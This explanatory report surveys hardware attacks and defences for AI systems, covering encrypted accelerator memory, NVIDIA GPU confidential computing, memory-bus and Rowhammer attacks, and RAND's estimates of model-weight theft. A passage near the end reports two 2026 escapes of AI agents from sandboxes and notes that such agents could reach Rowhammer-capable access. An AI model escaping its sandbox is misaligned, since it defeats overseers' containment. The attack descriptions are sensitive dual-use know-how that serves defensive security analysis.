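This extra data takes up space and bandwidth. Intel's original SGX, a technology for protecting programs on a CPU, stored a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes, which added 11% before counting the tags and the tree.

Hua and Suh, whose 2018 attack reconstructed networks from encrypted memory traffic, also helped develop a defence with lower overhead, *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020). An accelerator moves data in large pieces and in an order its designer knows, so it can compute the version numbers instead of storing them. The weights don't change during inference, so they can all share one version number. Each layer writes its output once per input, so the output of layer 3 for the seventh input can have the version number "7, 3". The chip only has to count inputs and track which layer it is computing. With no version numbers in DRAM,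 it doesn't need a hash tree either.

The tags remain, but each tag can cover a larger block. A 64-bit tag for every kilobyte adds 0.8% to the data, and *MgX* measured the same average increase in memory traffic for inference. In simulations of four image classifiers, the standard method made inference 1.15 times slower and training 1.24 times slower, while *MgX* slowed each by less than 1%.

The same group built a complete accelerator around this idea. The design that Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, present doesn't trust the host's CPU at all. The CPU still schedules the work, but none of the instructions it can send will make the accelerator output private data unencrypted. An FPGA prototype with encryption but no integrity checks ran at most 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator. In simulations of a larger chip modelled on Google's first TPU, full protection made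 inference about 5% slower, compared with 25% for the standard method. (One passage gives 1.05%, but the comparison table shows that this should be 1.05 times the original running time.)

*GuardNN* benchmarks BERT, but neither paper tested a model that generates text one token at a time, as chatbots do. The approach should still work, because such a model writes each token's entry in the KV cache only once. *GuardNN* treats the model's architecture as public and excludes power and electromagnetic attacks.

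The overhead may be harder to keep down on faster chips because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the encryption circuits have to keep up with the memory. *GuardNN* estimates that the first TPU would need 344 small AES engines, adding 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power. An H100's memory is about a hundred times as fast as that TPU's. The size and shape of the protected blocks also affect the overhead. If one layer writes its output in blocks of a different shape from those the next layer reads, the chip has to fetch extra data to check the tags. Lee and colleagues cite a method of choosing the blocks that improved performance by up to 33%.

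### How a confidential GPU starts up

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of the design is secret. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe a process with roughly these steps:

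1. The customer starts a confidential virtual machine, using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never sees.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. Each piece of its firmware has to carry a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different channels and directions.
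4. A firewall cuts off the host's direct access to the protected part of the GPU's memory and to most of its control registers.
5. The GPU proves what it is and which firmware it is running. This step is called attestation.
6. If the proof is valid, the customer's software can begin sending work to the GPU.

For attestation, the GPU signs a report containing fingerprints of its firmware and settings, using a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA built into the chip. Software in the virtual machine checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates, and that the fingerprints match NVIDIA's published reference values. The CPU produces a similar report about the virtual machine. A remote customer needs both reports, because a genuine GPU is of little use if the host can read the virtual machine that controls it.

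### Where the data are encrypted

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so when the customer sends a prompt, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a shared area of host memory called a staging buffer. The GPU copies it across the PCIe link, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected part of its own memory. The answer returns the same way. Anyone who taps the PCIe link or reads the staging buffer sees only encrypted prompts, answers and weights, which defeats the Hermes attack.

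The H100 does not encrypt data in HBM. NVIDIA's design relies on the firewall to block software and on the package to block probes. Gu and colleagues note that the threat model excludes attackers who open the package to reach the HBM, which would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip.

It is less clear whether the newer Blackwell generation encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does, but its experiments didn't include a Blackwell GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the data as encrypted in GPU memory, but it measured encryption overhead for PCIe, the command channel and NVLink, and did not audit the security. Neither paper is strong evidence of HBM encryption.

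Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted for the sake of speed, so someone who could tap those links could read it. Blackwell encrypts this traffic.

### What still leaks to the host

Gu and colleagues examined six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found no way to read a customer's prompts or weights, but some other information did leak.

The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not their headers. A malicious host can therefore see when the driver sends commands, and could change the markers that show which command comes next. This might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The time some transfers take also depends on their size. The host can read the driver's instruction to erase GPU memory and tamper with the signal that reports completion, but it can't alter the instruction.

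The firewall hides nearly all of the H100's register space from the host. When the team read all 16 megabytes of it from the host, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 fields returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of them mean.

The largest gap in the analysis is how CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on the GPU, protects the user's data and the model's weights. CUDA is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how it does this. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers too.

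A design called Trusted I/O would let an approved GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, without a staging buffer. In early 2026, neither Hopper nor Blackwell used it, although Linux had begun adding support.

### How much slower language models run

The arithmetic runs at full speed. The extra time comes mainly from encrypting transfers and from the encrypted command needed to start each GPU program. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a machine from Google Cloud and ran two models with and without protection. Asad and Grunseid made the same comparison for several models on their own server with eight B200 GPUs.

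| GPU and workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| **One H100, Mistral-7B** | First token 21.8% later; 15.0% fewer tokens per second |
| **One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B** | First token 27.8% later; 17.5% fewer tokens per second |
| **One B200, standard software** | About 35% to 39% |
| **One B200, adapted software** | Under 1% |
| **Four B200s, large mixture-of-experts model** | About 1.5% |
| **Eight B200s, same model** | About 3% |
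| **Eight B200s, training** | 10% to 13% |

(Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the lower, confidential figure. The table divides by the normal speed.)

The large difference between the two B200 results for a single GPU comes from software. Starting one GPU program takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test that started about 181 programs per token step, the step became 2.41 times slower. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as one unit, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Larger batches also help because they spread the fixed overhead over more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise reports that overhead on an H200 was high for small batches and short inputs and fell as they grew.

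Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low overhead figures. Their comparisons are careful and use the same disks and GPUs in both modes, but the best results require software that many operators don't yet run. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on a single H100, which is a safer starting point for an operator who hasn't tuned the software. They tested with Secure Boot off, so they make no claim about how secure that setup was.

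### Four attacks on the CPU's memory

A confidential GPU depends on the CPU because the virtual machine holds the keys to the encrypted link. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also effectively compromises the GPU's protection. Researchers have published many software attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP, most of which require firmware updates to fix. Four recent attacks go through the memory modules instead.

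| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BadRAM (2024)** | Brief access to a memory module, or software access if the module's settings are unlocked | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation |
| **Battering RAM (2025)** | A device between the CPU and a DDR4 module | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| **WireTap (2025)** | A device between the CPU and a DDR4 module | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, including its attestation key |
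| **TEE.fail (2025)** | A device between the CPU and a DDR5 module | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and trust in NVIDIA's GPU attestation |

BadRAM makes a memory module report a false size to the processor, so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The host can then use one address to get around the protection on the other. AMD responded with firmware that checks for this at startup. Battering RAM defeats such checks with a small circuit that behaves normally during startup and redirects memory requests later. Both attacks let the host put back old encrypted data, which freshness is meant to prevent.

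WireTap and TEE.fail observe encrypted memory traffic. The encryption has no version number, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat at an address knows that the value has repeated, and can recover a secret key from enough of these repeats. Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs* lists the lack of protection against replayed data in recent designs as another cause.

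Intel's first version of SGX had version numbers and a hash tree, but it protected only 128 megabytes. Later designs omitted those safeguards to cover a whole server's memory at an acceptable speed. The CPU can't use the shortcut from *MgX*, because it runs arbitrary programs whose memory accesses follow no fixed pattern.

Equipment for tapping modern memory now costs under $1,000, down from the estimate of around $170,000 in earlier research, so a small company or a determined individual can afford the attack. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail team extracted some attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel or AMD still listed as trustworthy.

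### What a stolen key means for a GPU customer

TEE.fail extracted the key that the CPU uses to sign its own report, not a secret key from an NVIDIA GPU. With that key, a dishonest host can run the customer's software in an ordinary virtual machine and sign a report that describes it as confidential. The GPU is genuine and passes NVIDIA's checks, so the customer sees two valid reports. But the host can read the virtual machine's memory, including the prompts, the weights and the keys for the GPU link. TEE.fail demonstrated that GPU work can run outside the protected environment and still pass attestation.

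BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap matter to GPU customers because they attack the kind of CPU protection that confidential GPUs rely on. BadRAM and Battering RAM worked against SEV-SNP, one of the two technologies that can provide this protection. None of the three attacks was demonstrated against GPU attestation.

An attacker who opens one server, perhaps their own, and steals its key can also sign false reports about servers elsewhere. A customer can limit this by accepting reports only from specific machines whose location somebody has verified. Intel or AMD can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

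### Is physical access a fair exclusion?

Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks fall outside their threat models, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to release mitigations for TEE.fail. Excluding these attacks is reasonable in some settings, such as when a customer rents a GPU from a large cloud provider. The most likely threats there are a hacker who has broken into the host's software, another tenant, or an administrator working remotely. None of them can easily fit a device under a memory module in a guarded building, and confidential computing makes all three much less dangerous.

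Excluding physical attacks is much harder to accept for a customer who distrusts the host itself, because the owner of a machine can open it at any time. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* summary describes these products as promising protection even when attackers fully control the host's software. That promise is narrower than protection from the host, and marketing can easily make the two sound the same.

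The companies' threat models are also inconsistent. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's GPU threat model as covering attackers with physical access to the machine, who may tap the PCIe link or remove the GPU. But the model inherits its assumptions from the underlying CPU, whose makers exclude attackers who tap the memory bus. The PCIe link is therefore strongly encrypted, while someone with a cheap device can still attack the memory bus a few centimetres away.

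This customer can trust an attestation report only about as much as the physical security of the building. An independent audit of the data centre would help, as would owning the hardware. Purely cryptographic methods remove the need to trust the host, but *GuardNN* lists one that makes a network about 100 times slower and another that makes it about 1,000 times slower. Lee and colleagues describe fully homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, as too slow for wide use.

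### Which attacks the protections stop

The table compares *GuardNN*-style memory protection with NVIDIA's confidential computing, assuming attestation is trustworthy and the customer has a whole GPU. Several entries are inferences from the design, because nobody has published a test.

| Earlier attack | Memory with encryption, tags and version numbers | NVIDIA confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
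| **Copying weights from DRAM or a bus** | Stops it | Stops it on PCIe; in HBM, relies at least partly on the package |
| **Inferring layers from memory traffic** | Leaves it open | Weakens it, because HBM has no exposed wires |
| **Rowhammer on a model's weights** | Stops wrong answers but can cause outages | Weakens it, because no other customer shares the GPU |
| **Taking over the host through GPU page tables** | Stops it if the tags also cover the page tables | Untested |
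| **Cache and page monitoring on the CPU** | Leaves it open | Leaves it open, as *SparSEEty* showed with TDX |
| **Spying through GPU caches and counters** | Leaves it open | Weakens it, because the GPU isn't shared and detailed profiling is off |
| **Reading leftover data on the GPU** | Leaves it open on the chip | Weakens it by wiping GPU memory before reuse |
| **Power and electromagnetic analysis** | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
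| **Clock and voltage faults** | Leaves them open | Weakens attacks through the driver, which the customer controls; leaves physical ones open |
| **Hardware Trojans** | Leaves them open | Leaves them open, because a Trojan can sit in a chip with a genuine certificate |
| **Outages** | Leaves them open | Leaves them open, because the host can always cut the power |

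## Which deployed systems are exposed?

Most of the experiments above relied on conditions that the researchers arranged themselves, such as access to the victim's machine, a probe next to the chip or a memory protection left off. A real system's exposure depends on how easily an attacker could get the same conditions. This varies widely between a camera in a customer's home, a graphics card shared by a university department, a GPU rented from a cloud provider and a developer's own data centre.

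### An edge device in a customer's hands

The owner of a device, or a thief, has unlimited time to open the case, attach probes and practise on identical boards. The published experiments took place under almost the same conditions. On commercial hardware, researchers have recovered some weights from Jetson boards and whole model architectures from the Edge TPU, copied a model out of a Raspberry Pi's chilled memory, and triggered a planted backdoor with an electromagnetic pulse. As of 2025, nobody had shown that an attacker could recover a language model's weights from the radiation of a chip in such a device.

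An attacker may have easier options. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored attacks on microcontrollers that run small models with only kilobytes of memory, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry severity scale that goes up to 10.

| Attack | Severity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Measuring power or radiation** | 4.2 | High |
| **Copying the memory through an exposed interface** | 4.6 | Low |
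| **Fault injection** | 5.7 | High |
| **Overwriting the memory through an exposed interface** | 6.1 | Low |
| **Eavesdropping on the device's network traffic** | 6.5 | Low |
| **Intercepting and changing that traffic** | 7.5 | High |
| **Tampering with a model update** | 7.5 | High |

The scores measure severity, not how often attacks happen. Still, a thief who can read the model through an open interface has no reason to spend ten days recording electromagnetic traces. Huckelberry and colleagues note that microcontrollers have built-in safeguards against such readout, so side channels matter mainly on devices whose manufacturer has used those safeguards.

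The same survey found about 347 publications on the models, hardware and software of such devices between 2015 and 2023, but only nine on their security. A particular chip with no published attacks is therefore most likely one that nobody has tried to attack.

A fault usually affects one device and harms its user. Model theft harms the manufacturer, because a single successful extraction reveals the model used in every device of that type.

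### How clouds share GPUs

Co-tenant attacks need a stranger's program on the same GPU, and cloud providers document less of this kind of sharing than the research might suggest. Google Cloud's sharing methods divide a GPU between containers in one cluster, which normally belongs to a single customer. Google Cloud suggests time-slicing for cases such as several users testing prototypes. These users are probably colleagues if the customer is a company, but they may be strangers if the customer runs a service for the public.

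AWS usually gives one virtual machine a whole physical GPU, an arrangement called pass-through (AWS, *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances*). In July 2025, it also began renting out fractions of a GPU. According to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025), these were its first partitioned GPU instances, and the smallest gets one-eighth of an NVIDIA L4 with 3 gigabytes of memory. If AWS sells the fractions of one card to different customers, up to eight customers can share it.

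*Fractional GPUs (AWS)*, a guide from the cloud management software company Cast AI, says that AWS's fractional GPUs don't support MIG and advises customers who need hardware isolation to choose a GPU that does. It also recommends fractional GPUs to companies that want to serve several customers without giving each a dedicated GPU, which adds another layer of sharing.

The L4 uses GDDR6 memory, as do all the cards on which Rowhammer has succeeded, but *GPUThor* tested only a small part of the L4's memory and found no bit flips. AWS's fractional instances are therefore a documented case of a large cloud provider splitting GDDR6 cards, but nobody has shown that the attack works on them.

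### A workstation GPU shared by several users

The evidence is strongest for GPUs shared between users. Anyone with an account can run programs on the card, and researchers have attacked GPU models that laboratories and smaller clouds use. On an RTX A6000, they crashed the GPU and took control of the host, in some cases with ECC on. On the same GPU model, they also found out which experts a language model was using. In all these experiments, the researchers controlled both the attacker and the victim. They have not shown an attack on another customer's work in a live cloud, where the attacker would also have to cope with other users' unpredictable workloads.

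OSG (2026), which coordinates a pool of computers for scientific research, warned its members on the day *GPUThor* appeared. It asked them to list their GPU models and memory types, starting with shared machines, GDDR6 cards and systems where users can run any GPU program. The pool has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which both use GDDR6, although NVIDIA hasn't confirmed either as vulnerable. OSG also passed on NVIDIA's advice to use data-centre products where security matters most. The published tests support this advice, since none has produced bit flips on a GPU with HBM, though NVIDIA also earns more from those products.

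A card with a single user can also be at risk. The Next Web points out that a downloaded model, a software package in a training script or an AI agent in a sandbox may run untrusted code on the GPU. An attacker without an account then only has to get the user to run that code.

### Who decides about ECC and the IOMMU?

Many cloud GPUs run with ECC on. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable GPU ECC mode* (2026) states that its container service enables ECC on every GPU by default. Customers whose accounts have permission can turn it off on one GPU model to free memory, but Alibaba Cloud warns that it won't restore any work lost as a result.

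Other providers differ in how much control they give customers over ECC. A tutorial from Hyperstack, a GPU cloud, describes ECC on a rented H100 as a setting the customer can change. In *Can't disable ECC on H200*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an AWS customer reports switching ECC off and finding it still on after a restart. Such posts show only what happened on a few machines.

Users in the forum thread *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell datacentrum ECC OFF* also report that they couldn't turn ECC off on a newer card with GDDR7. One explains that ECC is built into GDDR7. That describes on-die ECC, not the system-level ECC that NVIDIA recommends, so owners should check which is active.

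Tenants can sometimes control the ECC setting on virtual GPUs. NVIDIA's *ECC memory settings for a vGPU cannot be changed* recommends switching ECC on or off from inside the guest virtual machine as a workaround. An operator who relies on ECC therefore has to check that tenants haven't disabled it.

*GPUBreach* found two cloud providers renting out the most vulnerable cards, the A6000 and A4000, with ECC off, which is the worst default on record.

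Less is known about whether clouds turn on the IOMMU. Schneier on Security reports that it is off by default in the BIOS, but that report is about computers in general. A cloud that passes whole GPUs through to virtual machines has a strong reason to turn it on, because without it a customer's GPU could reach other customers' memory. This is an inference from how pass-through works, so a customer who depends on the IOMMU would need to ask the provider whether it is on.

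The host's IOMMU normally lets a GPU reach all the memory of the virtual machine it belongs to. The IOMMU can stop a malicious program from using the GPU to attack a neighbouring virtual machine, but not necessarily from taking over the one the program runs in.

### A data-centre GPU rented whole

A customer who rents a whole GPU with HBM does not share the chip with other customers. The chip is still exposed to the provider's staff, anyone who breaks into the provider's systems, and whoever supplies the software the customer runs.

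AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* lists the largest machines, which use NVIDIA's GB200, only in units of 36 to 72 GPUs. Up to 72 GPUs can share one NVLink network, so two customers with 36 each could in principle share one. Zhang and colleagues found leaks between virtual machines on linked GPUs, which would be relevant in that case, but they tested only much older hardware without the switches in these systems.

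The main open question is whether Rowhammer works on data-centre GPUs such as the A100. According to a report cited by The Next Web, *GPUThor* states that the attack's route to root access could also work on the A100, which uses the same class of error correction. The attack would need bit flips, which no published test has produced on an A100, but ruling them out would take longer tests on more cards. The answer matters more than it does for workstation cards because so many AI companies depend on data-centre GPUs.

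No one has published the recovery of a model's weights from the radiation of a data-centre GPU. The best-demonstrated attack on this deployment goes through the host's CPU. A dishonest provider can use a stolen attestation key to fake the proof that a confidential machine is genuine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7e instances* describes hardware and firmware designed so that nobody, including AWS's own employees, can access customers' workloads. If the design works as described, it keeps out a curious administrator, but the customer still has to trust AWS to have built and run it correctly.

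### A developer's own cluster

On a cluster that a developer owns and uses alone, outsiders have no legitimate way to run programs next to the model. The people with access are employees, contractors, maintenance staff and suppliers. Researchers have not published an attack on a large training cluster through power, radiation, caches or Rowhammer. They have demonstrated hardware Trojans only on their own designs. The hardware failures companies have documented, such as silent data corruption in Meta's Llama 3 training, were apparently accidental.

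Extracting weights through a physical side channel becomes much less practical as models grow. At the speed of the *BarraCUDA* analysis, one computer would need more than 11 million years to recover a trillion weights. An insider with permission to read the same weights could copy all 2 terabytes over an ordinary 10-gigabit network link in about 27 minutes. A side-channel attack would have to be billions of times faster to match that.

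A cluster that runs AI agents is less isolated, because agents write and run their own programs. The Next Web mentions two escapes in the summer of 2026, one by the Chinese model Kimi K3 from a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute and one by OpenAI's agents from a security exercise. Neither escape needed a hardware flaw. An agent that can run any GPU program has the access that a Rowhammer attack requires, although the clusters that train the largest models mostly use HBM.

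### The record of real attacks

All the attacks described above come from researchers. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* noted in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the flaw behind *GPUHammer*. OSG's warning of August 2026 mentions only researchers' demonstrations. This evidence includes no confirmed hardware attack on a machine learning system outside research, but it doesn't rule one out.

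How much the silence tells us depends on how likely an attack is to become public. Somebody has to notice it, identify the cause and then report it. If each attack has the same chance p of passing all three steps, the probability that n attacks leave no public report is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If ten attacks had happened and half of all such attacks become public, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.1%, so a lack of public reports would be good evidence that the ten attacks hadn't happened. If only 1% become public, that chance would be 90%, and a lack of reports would be almost no evidence either way.

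Both values of p are invented, but p for passive measurement is surely close to the lower one, because recording a chip's radiation changes nothing on the machine and a thief can use the stolen model in private. For silent corruption, p is probably also close to the lower value, because even an engineer who notices a wrong result is likely to blame a faulty chip.

Even a crash caused by an attack may not be publicly reported as one, because the owner may return the GPU under warranty and lose much of the evidence.

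The public record is even less complete for attacks by governments. RAND interviewed experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect models from theft. Many of those who worked in national security said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Easier ways to steal a model

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated how likely each was to succeed for five kinds of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table reproduces RAND's scores for some of the 38.

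| Method | Amateur | Professional opportunist | Crime group or insider | Ordinary state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social engineering** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Exposed passwords and keys** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Known flaws in outdated software** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Bribing or recruiting staff** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Direct physical access** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
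| **Side channels** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Breaking physical hardware security** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Model extraction** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An amateur therefore has about an even chance of succeeding with an exposed password, but at most a one in five chance with a side channel. Even in the top column, which covers operations with up to 1,000 specialists and $1 billion, side channels score only 3.

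The scores are rough estimates that combine the opinions of 32 experts, who disagreed particularly about side channels. They are for a victim with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if further steps are necessary. The ranking would be different for a company that has secured its passwords, updated its software and guarded against insiders, and side channels might matter more there.

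Anyone with an account can attempt model extraction by sending queries through the public interface, but RAND's experts rated it no higher than side channels. Distillation, which trains an imitation on the model's answers, scored slightly higher for crime groups and insiders. RAND said both methods could change very rapidly, so the 2024 scores may already be out of date.

RAND's scores also predate the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. Someone trying to steal model weights would mainly use such an attack to turn an ordinary account into full control of a machine. RAND already gave crime groups and insiders a 5 for this step by any method, so Rowhammer gives them another way to do something they could probably do already. But an update removes a software flaw, while according to OSG, NVIDIA's guidance is that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix a weakness in the memory chips. On a machine with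 up-to-date software, Rowhammer may therefore be the only remaining way to gain full control.

RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the design knowledge behind models instead of their weights. It identifies 44 ways to obtain that knowledge. The experts consulted for the study rated methods that exploit people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs. Reconstructing a model's architecture through cache or power attacks takes a lot of work, but an employee can reveal it in a conversation or on a visible screen. The measures proposed for the two highest security levels still include rooms shielded against electromagnetic leaks, so the study doesn't dismiss physical side channels when the attacker is a state.

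Neither study covers attackers who want to corrupt a model or shut it down. The limited evidence on these attackers again favours simpler methods. In *Lightning*, altering the input image produced a chosen wrong answer more reliably than voltage faults did. Attackers can also mix the two approaches. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) examines how software and hardware flaws can be combined against systems built from several language models.
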